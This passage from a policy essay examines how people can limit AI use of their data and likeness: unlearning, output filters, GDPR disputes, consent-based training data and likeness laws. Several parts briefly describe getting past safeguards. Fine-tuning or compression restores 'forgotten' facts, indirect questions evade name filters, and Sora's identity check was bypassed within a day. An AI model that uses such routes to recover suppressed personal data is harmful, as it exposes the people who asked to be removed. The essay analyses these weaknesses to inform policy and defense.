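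Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to "shallow forgetting." Most methods mainly changed the last layers of the network and left much of the information in the earlier ones. When they changed several layers at once, recovery after fine-tuning fell to 30.4%, with much less damage than RMU caused. They also used 424 TOFU questions to test recall of the invented authors' birth dates and birthplaces. Gradient ascent reduced direct recall from 42% to zero, but fine-tuning brought it back to 26%, compared with 2% for a model that had never learned about the authors.

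How much this matters depends on who is asking. A neighbor who types the librarian's name into a chatbot is using the first method, and unlearning worked well against that. Fine-tuning takes more effort, but anyone can do it to an open-weight model, and some companies sell it as a service for closed ones. The researchers also trained the model on the emails five times, so it may have retained them more firmly than a large model would retain a staff page that appeared once in its training data.

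Compression, a more ordinary step, can also undo unlearning. People often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, for example by storing each weight as one of only 16 values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can bring facts back. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so compression cancels the change. Developers keep such changes small to avoid damaging the model, which makes them more likely to disappear. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that compression weakens forgetting more than it harms the model's general usefulness.

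Newer removal methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of the removed information after compressing its models to 8 or 4 bits per weight. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also held up on books, where the score for word-for-word recall was 0.9 before and after 4-bit compression, but on news articles the score rose from 1.1 to 5.8. Neither test involved facts about private individuals, and a method that withstands compression may not withstand fine-tuning.

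### Effects on other people

Unlearning also affects people who did not ask for it. When Chen and colleagues targeted a fifth of the people in their experiment, the model lost everyone else's contact details almost as completely. Targeting only 5% of the people pushed direct recall below 1% for everyone. After fine-tuning, the details came back at nearly the same rate for targeted and untargeted people.

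Who had emailed whom did not predict whose details the model also lost, so removing the librarian would not necessarily remove her colleagues. The best predictor was whether two people's details pushed the weights in similar directions during training, with a correlation of 0.73, which nobody could guess from knowing the people. Some people may welcome losing their contact details this way, because few want a chatbot to give out their phone number. But a local author who wants readers to find her would be less pleased if her details disappeared because the librarian's did.

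Approximate unlearning may also increase the privacy risk for some people whose data is kept. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports this effect in models trained with differential privacy.

Even perfect retraining doesn't guarantee privacy, as *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains. A simple average shows one way this can happen. Suppose a library publishes the average pay of its ten staff as $40,000. The librarian withdraws her data, and the library publishes a new average of $39,000 for the other nine. Anyone who has both figures can calculate her pay:

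10 × $40,000 − 9 × $39,000 = $49,000

Someone who keeps the old version of an open-weight model can compare it with the new one in the same way, although a model's weights are much harder to interpret than an average.

### What a model can produce without the data

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 that includes computer scientists and lawyers, have a more basic objection. Most people who ask for removal are worried about what a model produces, but taking data out does not guarantee that similar output will stop, because a model can produce things that were never in its training data.

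In one example, a developer removes a person's records by retraining the model from scratch, but the model still contains patterns from the records of similar people. A user enters the person's address and demographic details, which may be public, and asks about the person's health. The model combines these details with the patterns and reveals a sensitive fact from the removed records. A user can also paste a removed document back into the prompt, and the model will use it as if it had never been removed.

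Removing a fictional character from a model raises a similar problem. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained on freely licensed photographs and no copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a recognizable version of him because some of the photographs were personal snapshots that happened to show him. A developer who wanted to prevent this would have to remove enough related material to eliminate the character, but removing everything related to mice and cartoons would ruin the model for other uses.

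The objection is weaker for facts that nobody could guess. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a model could still generate a phone number after a developer has removed it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. It could, but a random ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. In the Enron test, training without the emails reduced direct recall of contact details from 14.5% to 0.02%. Removal can therefore greatly help protect the librarian's phone number and birth date, provided that the developer finds every copy, but it can do much less to hide her sex, her probable income or anything else that her name or neighborhood suggests.

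Unlearning researchers can also reply that they never promised to control what a model outputs. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition requires only a model that could have come from training without the data. If such a model estimates the librarian's income, it does so from other people's data, as it would have if she had never gone online. This is a fair answer about the technical goal, but that goal may not be what people want from a right to erasure.

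More recent work accepts much of the criticism. Xu and colleagues distinguish between deleting a record, suppressing an answer and removing an influence, and say that each needs its own evidence. They say a developer that claims removal should set limits in advance on how much influence may remain and how much other ability the model may lose, then test again after later updates. They also extend the task beyond the model to search indexes, caches and the memories that AI agents keep. If the librarian's sister once asked an agent for advice about her, the agent may have saved a note that changing the model's weights would not delete. Chen and colleagues treat the recovery of forgotten facts as a defect that deeper changes to the network could fix. None of these replies solves the problem of users supplying the information in the prompt.

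Bogen and colleagues still think unlearning can support a reasonable effort to comply with the law, as long as judges and policymakers don't expect it to work perfectly.

### Blocking a name in the output

Filters are much cheaper than retraining. The developer adds software that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks or changes any that contain the person's information. The CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, or as a stopgap until the next training run, if the developer can show that people can't easily get around them.

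The simplest filter is a list of blocked names. The list has to contain the librarian's name, so the company keeps a record of her for as long as the filter runs. The filter would also block answers about anyone else with the same name, and a user could get around it by asking who runs the library in her town. If a chatbot discusses most names but refuses to discuss hers, a user can also work out that she probably objected.

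The CNIL therefore prefers general rules to a list. A filter can look for any personal data in an answer and replace it with a placeholder, unless the system's purpose is to provide such data. This would protect people who have never heard of the model, and nobody would stand out for having objected. But many people use chatbots to ask about politicians, authors and athletes, so the filter would have to distinguish public figures from private individuals. It could misclassify someone like a librarian quoted once in a local newspaper.

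A filter is also part of the service rather than the model. If a company releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. The CNIL says that model providers must make sure that somebody applies the filter, but a private user has little reason to apply it.

### Whether a model contains personal data

European law gives people rights over personal data, so their right to have a model changed may depend on whether it contains any. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argued that language models do not contain personal data. The authority later published the guide to Meta's objection form.

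The authority based its argument on how models process text. Software splits text into fragments called tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. The name Mia Müller becomes "M," "ia," " Mü" and "ller," and training records how likely each fragment is to follow others. The model stores these relationships, not the name. The authority argued that a fragment like "ller" points to nobody. It contrasted this with identifiers that the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or something they own. Researchers had extracted personal details from models, but the authority thought such attacks too difficult and expensive to count as a realistic way to identify someone.

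On this view, the librarian could demand correction or erasure of what a chatbot says about her, but not of anything in the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

The EDPB took a different position that December. It said that regulators must judge each model separately, and that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

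The EDPB's test fits the evidence better. Software can reproduce a face from a compressed photograph that doesn't store it as a row of pixels, and a model can likewise reproduce personal data even though, as the Hamburg argument shows, it doesn't store a name as a string of letters. GPT-4o correctly gave at least 83% of famous people's birth dates, too many to be chance, and getting them took no sophisticated attack. The CNIL, applying the EDPB's opinion, says that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. A developer that relied on weak unlearning could also fail the test, because the probability of extraction is hardly insignificant if ordinary compression brings back what the developer removed.

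The Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its earlier view. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that its representative did so in May 2025, at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training. The official minutes don't record what the authority said, so the account relies on two people who were there, one of whom was involved on the side suing Meta. The court allowed the training to go ahead.

In a later copyright case, GEMA, a German music rights organization, sued OpenAI, and the court found infringement because song lyrics had gone into the model and come out almost complete. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, suggests that the reasoning could matter for data protection too. But Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, says this ruling and the one in Getty Images v Stability AI, about an image generator, diverge on how to treat the model itself. Copyright infringement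 also depends on whether someone has copied a work, and a model could contain facts about a person without copying anyone's words.

Showing that a model contains personal data about many people may not be enough for someone as obscure as the librarian, because it may contain none about her. The CNIL recommends that developers query the model to check, and they may ask her for prompts that she thinks reveal her data. If they find none of her data but can't rule out that the model contains some, they should tell her so.

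### Complaints about false statements

Some people want a model to stop generating claims about them that were never true. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a user whom ChatGPT had described as accused of murdering two of his children and trying to murder the third. noyb argues that this breaks the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

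Exact unlearning would be little use here, because the training data may not contain the accusation. The model seems to have generated it from patterns in other texts. Retraining without every page about the man might even make matters worse, because the model would have less correct information about him. Fine-tuning or a filter is more likely to help, though the tests on Enron emails suggest that a substitute answer can be easy to reverse. The CNIL gives false accusations of crime as an example of harm that should count in a person's favor when a developer weighs a request.

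The Irish regulator took over the case in June 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* tracks an earlier complaint about inaccurate data on a person and OpenAI's failure to give access to that data. noyb filed that complaint in Austria in April 2024, and it was still pending in December 2025.

The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in spring 2023. The Polish investigation followed a complaint by a security researcher, Lukasz Olejnik, about invented details of his life. Italy went furthest and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reports that the decision rested almost entirely on one procedural point. The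 court therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had handled people's data lawfully. The main accusations, as the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists them, included failing to report a data breach, failing to identify a legal ground before training, and having no system to check users' ages. Removal from the model was not among them.

### Orders to delete whole models

American regulators have sometimes avoided the problem of targeted removal by ordering a company to destroy the entire model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained Facebook users' data through an app. The order covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. In January 2021, the FTC reached a similar settlement with Everalbum, which had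 90 days to delete all models built even partly from illegally collected user data.

Such an order needs no unlearning method and no search for individual records, because it removes everyone's data at once. It also takes away the company's reward for collecting data illegally, which deleting the data alone would not do. A regulator may be willing to destroy a face-recognition model that one company built from its own users' photographs, but it would be far more reluctant to destroy a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people because the developer had mishandled some of the data. Bogen and colleagues similarly say that requiring a company to erase a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of the GDPR.

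The librarian couldn't obtain an order like this herself, because the FTC decides which companies to pursue. The agency may also be losing interest in the remedy. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures," though he added that all options remained available. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that on the same day, the agency released a settlement in which the companies behind the dating app OkCupid agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

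## Training only on data given with consent

A developer that never trains on a person's data without permission has nothing to remove later. Some developers say they work this way, but the permission often comes from someone other than the people the data describes.

### Whose permission a developer has

"Consent" can mean any of four standards. Under an open license, a copyright owner lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. Under a paid license, a developer buys permission from whoever holds the rights, such as a photo agency. Under an opt-out standard, a developer uses publicly available data unless the website's owner has objected. The strictest standard requires agreement from the person whose face, voice or words are in the data.

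Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street as the librarian wades across it. The newspaper could publish the picture under an open license, sell it to an AI company, or leave its website open to AI crawlers. In each case a developer could train on the picture and meet one of the standards without asking the librarian, who doesn't own the copyright.

Some training data is given with the person's own agreement. Volunteers record speech for Common Voice, a collection run by the nonprofit Mozilla. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Swiss privacy company Proton agreed to share voluntary feedback from users of its assistant Lumo with the researchers behind Apertus, a Swiss language model. But a large language model needs trillions of words, far more than such schemes supply, so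 projects that try to train one with permission rely on licenses or opt-outs instead.

### The Common Pile

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it meant to be openly licensed or free of copyright. The text includes research papers, patents, court decisions, American books published before 1929, questions and answers from the StackExchange sites, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

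People often repost others' work under an open license they had no right to grant. To avoid this "license laundering," the researchers left out sources whose labels they didn't trust and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. Before training, they filtered out non-English text, badly scanned pages, toxic passages and near-duplicates. They also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders.

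They did not try to remove names. A court decision can be free of copyright and still describe someone's bankruptcy. If the history society had posted its video on YouTube under an open license, a transcript of what the librarian said could have ended up in such a dataset without her knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that even authors who chose an open license may not have expected this use, though many licenses cover media and formats "now known or hereafter devised."

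The researchers trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and amount of training, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was good at academic knowledge and programming but weaker at everyday common sense, possibly because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sports. A dataset that excludes the librarian's gardening forum may therefore produce a model that knows less about ordinary life.

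The second model performed about as well as Llama 2. But Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens, so they were already short of suitable text.

### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing center released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights.

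Apertus could use much more text than Comma because its makers relied mainly on opt-outs. Web archives usually check a site's robots.txt file only when they copy a page, so a page copied in 2016 stays in the archive even if the owner blocks AI crawlers in 2024. The Apertus team listed the million English-language sites and the million non-English sites that contributed the most text, and fetched their robots.txt files in January 2025. It then deleted all text from sites that blocked AI crawlers, including pages copied as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

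If the team couldn't find a robots.txt file, it treated the site as usable. The gardening forum would have stayed in the data if its owner had never heard of AI crawlers.

The team also filtered for quality and removed the 5% of documents that software rated most toxic in each of nine languages. It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers, except in code and mathematical data, where the detection software produced too many false positives. It did not try to replace names or phone numbers.

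To stop the model from reciting its training data, the team used Goldfish loss, which leaves about one in fifty tokens out of what the model learns to predict. A model reproducing a long passage has to guess the skipped tokens, so its output soon diverges from the original. In tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The method is less effective for short facts. If each token has a one in fifty chance of being skipped, there is about a 90% chance that no token in a five-token birth date is skipped (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

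The table compares the chat version of Apertus with two open-weight models of similar size from the same evaluation. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Difficult mathematics | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense in many languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

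Respecting opt-outs probably explains little of this gap. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models trained in the same way, one with the opted-out sites and one without. The model trained without them averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and language, and the other averaged 42.5%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers barely changed the result. Respecting opt-outs did hurt performance in biomedicine, where major publishers have blocked crawlers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues offer another reason for the weak mathematics and programming scores: most rival models had gone through an extra stage of training that Apertus had not.

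But one reason opt-outs have so little effect on model performance is that they remove little text. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a long run of text with New York Times articles. Filtering out sites that had opted out reduced these documents from 0.354% of the data to 0.267%, a drop of about a quarter, largely because other sites had republished the material. Filtering also lowered the share of news in the data and raised the share of personal blogs. Most bloggers don't have the lawyers and technicians who tell publishers about crawlers.

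### Where these models stand in 2026

The Apertus team released version 1.5 in July 2026. It accepts images and sound as well as text, which made the question of consent harder. The model learned from people who volunteered their voices and from others who were not asked. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required by the EU's AI Act, lists the volunteer recordings of Common Voice alongside speech from podcasts and YouTube. For images, the team used 12 million pictures from LAION and a version of DataComp-1B, which was selected from CommonPool, the collection in which blurring software missed so many faces.

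The opt-out list still dates from January 2025, although some of the data is from as late as April 2026. If a site's owner blocked AI crawlers in summer 2025, the team could still have used older copies of its pages. The summary describes its datasets as permissively licensed, but the license on FineWeb-2, its main source of web text, covers the collection as a whole. Kandpal and colleagues point out that such a license leaves the copyright in each page with its author.

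People can ask the Swiss AI team to remove their personal data. According to *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team responds by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. But the team made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further. A later version made the same way could retain what 1.0 had learned about the librarian, even if the new data contained nothing about her.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people have downloaded Apertus more than four million times and that the canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate official documents. Outside users found version 1.5 better than the first, but one Zurich agency had not yet used it for clients. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that works with the model, estimated that version 1.0 launched about two years behind the best American models. One of the project's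 leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus isn't meant to compete with them.

Apertus is therefore a practical choice for some work, particularly translation, but not a replacement for a leading chatbot. The Comma models are further behind, since they matched only systems released in 2023 and 2024.

### Certified and licensed models

Most developers publish far less about their data than these two projects do, so customers have to trust the developers' claims or rely on an outside check. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit launched in January 2024, certifies companies and models that generate text, images, music or speech. Its *Licensed Model Certification* accepts training data that is supplied under a contract with a rights holder, openly licensed, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. Developers must also check the rights to data from outside sources and keep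 records of what they used, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

The Common Pile's sources would fit these categories if their licenses are genuine. Most of Apertus's training data would not, because a web page whose owner hasn't objected is not a licensed page. The flood photograph would qualify if the developer had bought a license for it from a stock library, which Fairly Trained counts as consent. The organization says in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* that it doesn't see this as the end of the debate over what creators' consent should involve. That debate doesn't cover the librarian, though, who did not create the picture.

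A certificate also has to specify which parts of a product it covers. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that an image generator may combine three models, each trained on different data and some made by other companies. A company could truthfully advertise one licensed component even if the product's other components were trained on scraped pictures.

CommonCanvas is an image generator whose makers collected about 70 million images under Creative Commons licenses to train it. It learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's snapshots. The photographers had licensed their pictures, but the licenses did not settle the rights to the character or establish whether the families photographed with him had given any consent.

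### Imitating strangers after learning from volunteers

Even if everyone in the training data had agreed, the finished model could still be used on people who had not. Microsoft trained its voice-cloning model VALL-E on recordings from LibriVox, whose volunteers read old books aloud and place the recordings in the public domain. Few collections of speech come with clearer permission, although the volunteers probably didn't foresee voice cloning. Yet VALL-E could clone the voice of someone who had never volunteered.

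The same goes for inference, which can rely on general patterns learned from people who consented. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out the people who object would hardly weaken those patterns.

Training only on data given with consent protects people best against having their data used for training, provided that they gave the consent themselves. It should also make models less likely to recall facts about them, such as birth dates, unless those facts appear in a public-domain document or a chatbot finds them by searching the web.

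### Cost, coverage and the advantage to large companies

Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote a model's training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Supporters of licensing can reply that a high price is no reason to pay nothing, and that the Common Pile required no such payments because its text was already free to use. But training a model is expensive even when the data is free. The Swiss supercomputing center committed over 10 million hours of processor time to Apertus and related research, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. Payments to copyright holders also wouldn't reach most of the people the text describes.

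Asking for permission can also narrow the range of text a model learns from. The Common Pile is almost entirely in English and leans toward writing by scientists, officials and authors who died long ago. The makers of a small Tamil model had so little digital text that they used software to read scanned pages, then found that the terms of two such programs restricted training on the results. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that they wrote to both companies and that neither had given permission by October 26, 2026.

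Apertus is the best reply to this objection, because it covers far more languages than most models even though its developers respect opt-outs. In October 2026, *Lia Rumantscha*, an article in the Swiss trade magazine Persönlich, reported that Apertus had become much better at Romansh, which few people speak, partly thanks to a translation system from the language's umbrella organization. A community can therefore choose to supply what the web lacks. Respecting opt-outs sacrifices little outside English, but this may not mean that those writers are happy to take part, since the owners of their websites may be less likely to know how to refuse.

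The objection about large companies is harder to answer. When Fairly Trained launched, VentureBeat reported that licenses for training data cost millions of dollars a year, which universities and startups can seldom afford. A company with billions of users could also ask them for permission in its own app, but a new competitor would have no users to ask. Openly licensed collections help smaller developers, and the Apertus team bought no commercial licenses. But both projects remain well behind companies with more data and money. Letting everyone train without consent wouldn't remove that advantage, because the largest platforms already hold the most data about their users.

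## Laws and platform rules on using someone's likeness

The defenses described so far all try to control data about the librarian, while a likeness law forbids certain uses of her name, face or voice without her permission. Under such a law, it would not matter whether someone cloned her voice from ten seconds of the history society's video or a hundred hours of recordings, or whether the cloning system had been trained only on volunteers' voices.

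In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, accused the company Lovo of selling AI clones of their voices. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that Judge Oetken dismissed their copyright claim about training because they had not properly described how the training happened, though he let them try again. He also dismissed their copyright claim about the clones, since copyright protects a recording but not the qualities of the voice in it. But he let their claims proceed under New York's right of publicity, which restricts commercial use of a person's identity. The actors still had to prove those claims, but could do so without tracing their recordings through Lovo's training data.

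### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying customers comments on their writing under the names of real people, including the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. It also used the names of some fairly obscure academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Grammarly appears not to have asked any of them for permission.

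In her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), the journalist Julia Angwin describes how the tool worked. When a customer submitted a text, the tool searched for experts suited to it. It then displayed a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin," with a short account of her career, and put brief comments under her name beside passages, such as "Lead with personal stake." Clicking a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, and another click inserted an example into the text.

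Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive of Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, said the tool drew on publicly available information from other companies' language models. If those models already associated Angwin's name with her work, Grammarly may have needed little more than her name to imitate her. In that case, keeping her articles from Grammarly would not have prevented the imitation.

The imitation seems to have been poor. Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly ‘Misappropriated’ Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit* quotes Angwin as "surprised at how bad it was." In one case, the tool suggested under her name that a writer add an anecdote about a fictional person. Angwin said following this advice could end a journalist's career, according to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*. The poor quality made the harm worse for Angwin because her name was on the advice, although a data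 protection regulator might see a bad imitation as evidence that a model holds little about someone.

The tool ran for at least six months before the protests began. Grammarly had not told the experts about it, and to check whether it used their names, they would have needed a paid account and a text on a subject for which the tool would choose them. Angwin has reported on privacy for much of her career, but she found out only from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, who had discovered his own name in the tool.

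In March 2026, after journalists reported on Expert Review, Superhuman set up an email inbox where people could ask to opt out. Hundreds of people would have had to write in themselves, though most had no reason to know that Grammarly was using their names. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, was also among the experts and could not ask, because he died in 1996. On March 11, Superhuman announced that it was disabling the tool. Angwin filed her lawsuit the same day on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the company had used in the tool without consent.

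Mehrotra apologized and said that the tool had "missed the mark," but he called the legal claims "without merit." He also said that few people had used the tool and that the company had announced its withdrawal before Angwin sued. Withdrawing the tool prevents further harm but doesn't settle whether the company owes anything for the earlier use. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed John G. Koeltl as the judge and showed no ruling in June 2026.

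Grammarly says it never claimed the experts took part. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that this was "garbage," because the names made the feedback seem more credible. Kaag has a stake in this, since he spent 30 hours recording commentary for a chatbot about Thoreau's *Walden* that the company Rebind made under contract. But his work also shows that a company can build such a product with the expert's agreement.

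The words "inspired by" may also protect Grammarly less than it might appear, because New York's law forbids using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent, even if nobody is deceived. The company might do better to argue that it was discussing published ideas. A writing teacher can tell a paying class what Stephen King would probably cut, and few people would want King to be able to prevent it. The court may have to decide whether attaching King's name to hundreds of automated comments is different from what the teacher does.

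### How the laws differ

New York's law is one of several ways to forbid the misuse of someone's identity. The table compares it with four newer measures.

| Measure | What it forbids without consent | Who must act, and how fast | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade | The person sues, and a court decides | News and other uses outside advertising and trade | In force |
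| Denmark's likeness bill | Sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice | The person reports it, and the platform must act promptly | Satire, parody and social criticism, unless they are seriously harmful misinformation | Introduced October 8, 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images of a person, whether real or AI-generated | The person reports it, and the platform has 48 hours | For the criminal offense, matters of public concern | In force, with the removal duty since May 2026 |
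| US NO FAKES Act | Publishing a realistic digital replica of a person's voice or appearance | The person reports it, and the platform must remove it as soon as is practical | News, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody | Proposed |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Offering or using AI tools that make sexualized images of real people | Companies must comply before anyone makes an image | Tools with effective safeguards | Applied from December 2, 2026 |

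New York's law is the only one of the five that clearly covers Angwin's complaint, because Grammarly used her name but not her face or voice. The Authors Guild supports the NO FAKES Act but has asked Congress to add explicit protection for authors' names. The Guild also wants a federal law because a writer's rights depend on where the writer lives.

The Danish bill covers everyone, famous or not, even if no one makes money from the imitation. If a neighbor posted a fake video of the librarian insulting a reader, the Danish bill would apply, but New York's law probably would not, because the neighbor was not advertising or selling anything. The librarian would still have to take action herself (Lindahl, *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*). Because the bill would make it unlawful to share the video, she could report it to the platform as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services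 Act. Denmark promoted this approach to other EU countries during its presidency of the Council in 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

Denmark's draft copyright rules on deepfakes were supposed to take effect on July 1, 2026, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). But the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Cyprus had already enacted a similar right in March, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

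Both countries put the new right in their copyright laws. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call the Danish version fundamentally flawed and argue that copyright is the wrong framework. Copyright normally rewards someone for creating a work, and people don't create their own faces. It also usually lets owners sell their rights, which makes it less suitable for protecting a person's appearance. Denmark could have put the right in another law and still helped victims get videos removed, because the Digital Services Act covers illegal content of every kind. Removal may matter more to victims than which law makes a video illegal.

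France treats non-sexual fakes differently. It punishes people who share AI-generated images or speech of someone without consent, but only if the content is neither obviously artificial nor labeled. Under this rule, the neighbor could lawfully post the video of the librarian with a clear label. Viewers wouldn't be deceived, but the video could still humiliate the librarian. France has a separate offense for sexual deepfakes, where a label does little to help the person depicted.

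The EU's ban on nudification apps targets the tools rather than the images. Kammer (2026) reported the European Parliament's approval on June 16 in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*. The ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act, separate from the proposed GDPR changes described earlier. It doesn't depend on a victim finding and reporting an image, so it is the only one of the five that protects people who never learn of the abuse. Companies that break the AI Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines give established companies a good reason to comply, but may not deter anonymous website operators outside Europe.

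### Identity checks before copying

Some companies check that a voice or face belongs to the user before they copy it. For a voice, the service can ask the user to read an unpredictable sentence aloud. Speaker-verification software then compares the new recording with the uploaded sample. If the words are right and the voices are similar enough, the service makes the clone. The operators of ByteDance's Jimeng app announced a similar live check after the company suspended its face-to-voice feature.

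Because the sentence is unpredictable, a fraudster can't play an old recording of the librarian, but they can still type the sentence into an open-weight cloning model and play the result. The service could demand a closer match, but it would then turn away more honest customers, because a person's voice varies from one recording to the next.

Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four, including Lovo's, had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed. Users mostly had to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. In 2024, a magician cloned President Biden's voice with ElevenLabs, and no check prevented it.

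OpenAI built consent into the app it launched with its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025. A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of themselves moving their head and reading out numbers. They then chose who could put them in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see and delete videos others made with their likeness, including unpublished drafts, and could withdraw permission.

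This is an opt-in, so someone who had never heard of Sora was supposed to be protected without doing anything. It also let people find out when their likeness was used, which Grammarly's experts could not do. But the system depended on the identity check, which Reality Defender said it got past within a day of the launch. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from showing that such checks fail. The rule also did not protect the dead at first. OpenAI stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. only after his family complained about disrespectful videos.

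Permission can also be hard to use well. If the librarian let her friends put her in videos, she would be agreeing to scenes she had not seen. She could delete a video she disliked, but someone might already have downloaded it.

### Searching for a likeness after upload

Video sites can also search for imitations made elsewhere. YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators in its partner program in October 2025. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. Software compares the face with those in newly uploaded videos and shows the creator any matches. The creator can ask YouTube to remove a video, and YouTube decides whether the video breaks its rules.

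A person who wants protection from copies has to give the company a clear sample of their face and proof that it is theirs. Someone who has kept their photographs offline may reasonably refuse. A creator with hundreds of public videos gives up less, because their face is already available, but the company still gains a verified record linking it to a legal name.

A match shows only that a face looks similar. The video might be a fake, a real clip of the creator or a video of someone who resembles them. Errors also add up on a large site. If software compares the librarian's face with ten million new videos a day and wrongly matches one in a million, it will send her ten videos of strangers every day. A stricter threshold would reduce these false matches but miss more fakes, especially those with poor lighting or an altered face.

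The site could try to separate real videos from generated ones automatically, but this can fail badly. A site that relied on the old detector in Baroudi and colleagues' voice study could have deleted more real speech than fake. A company with its own data can probably do better, but outsiders can't judge how much better without published error rates. Those rates should include the share of fakes missed, because a creator who sees no matches can't tell whether there are no fakes or the software missed them.

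The first version of YouTube's service also looked for faces but not voices. It would not have found a video that played a clone of the librarian's voice over a photograph of the library. It searched only YouTube, so a person would need to submit their face again to every other site that offered a similar service.

### Uses that likeness rules don't reach

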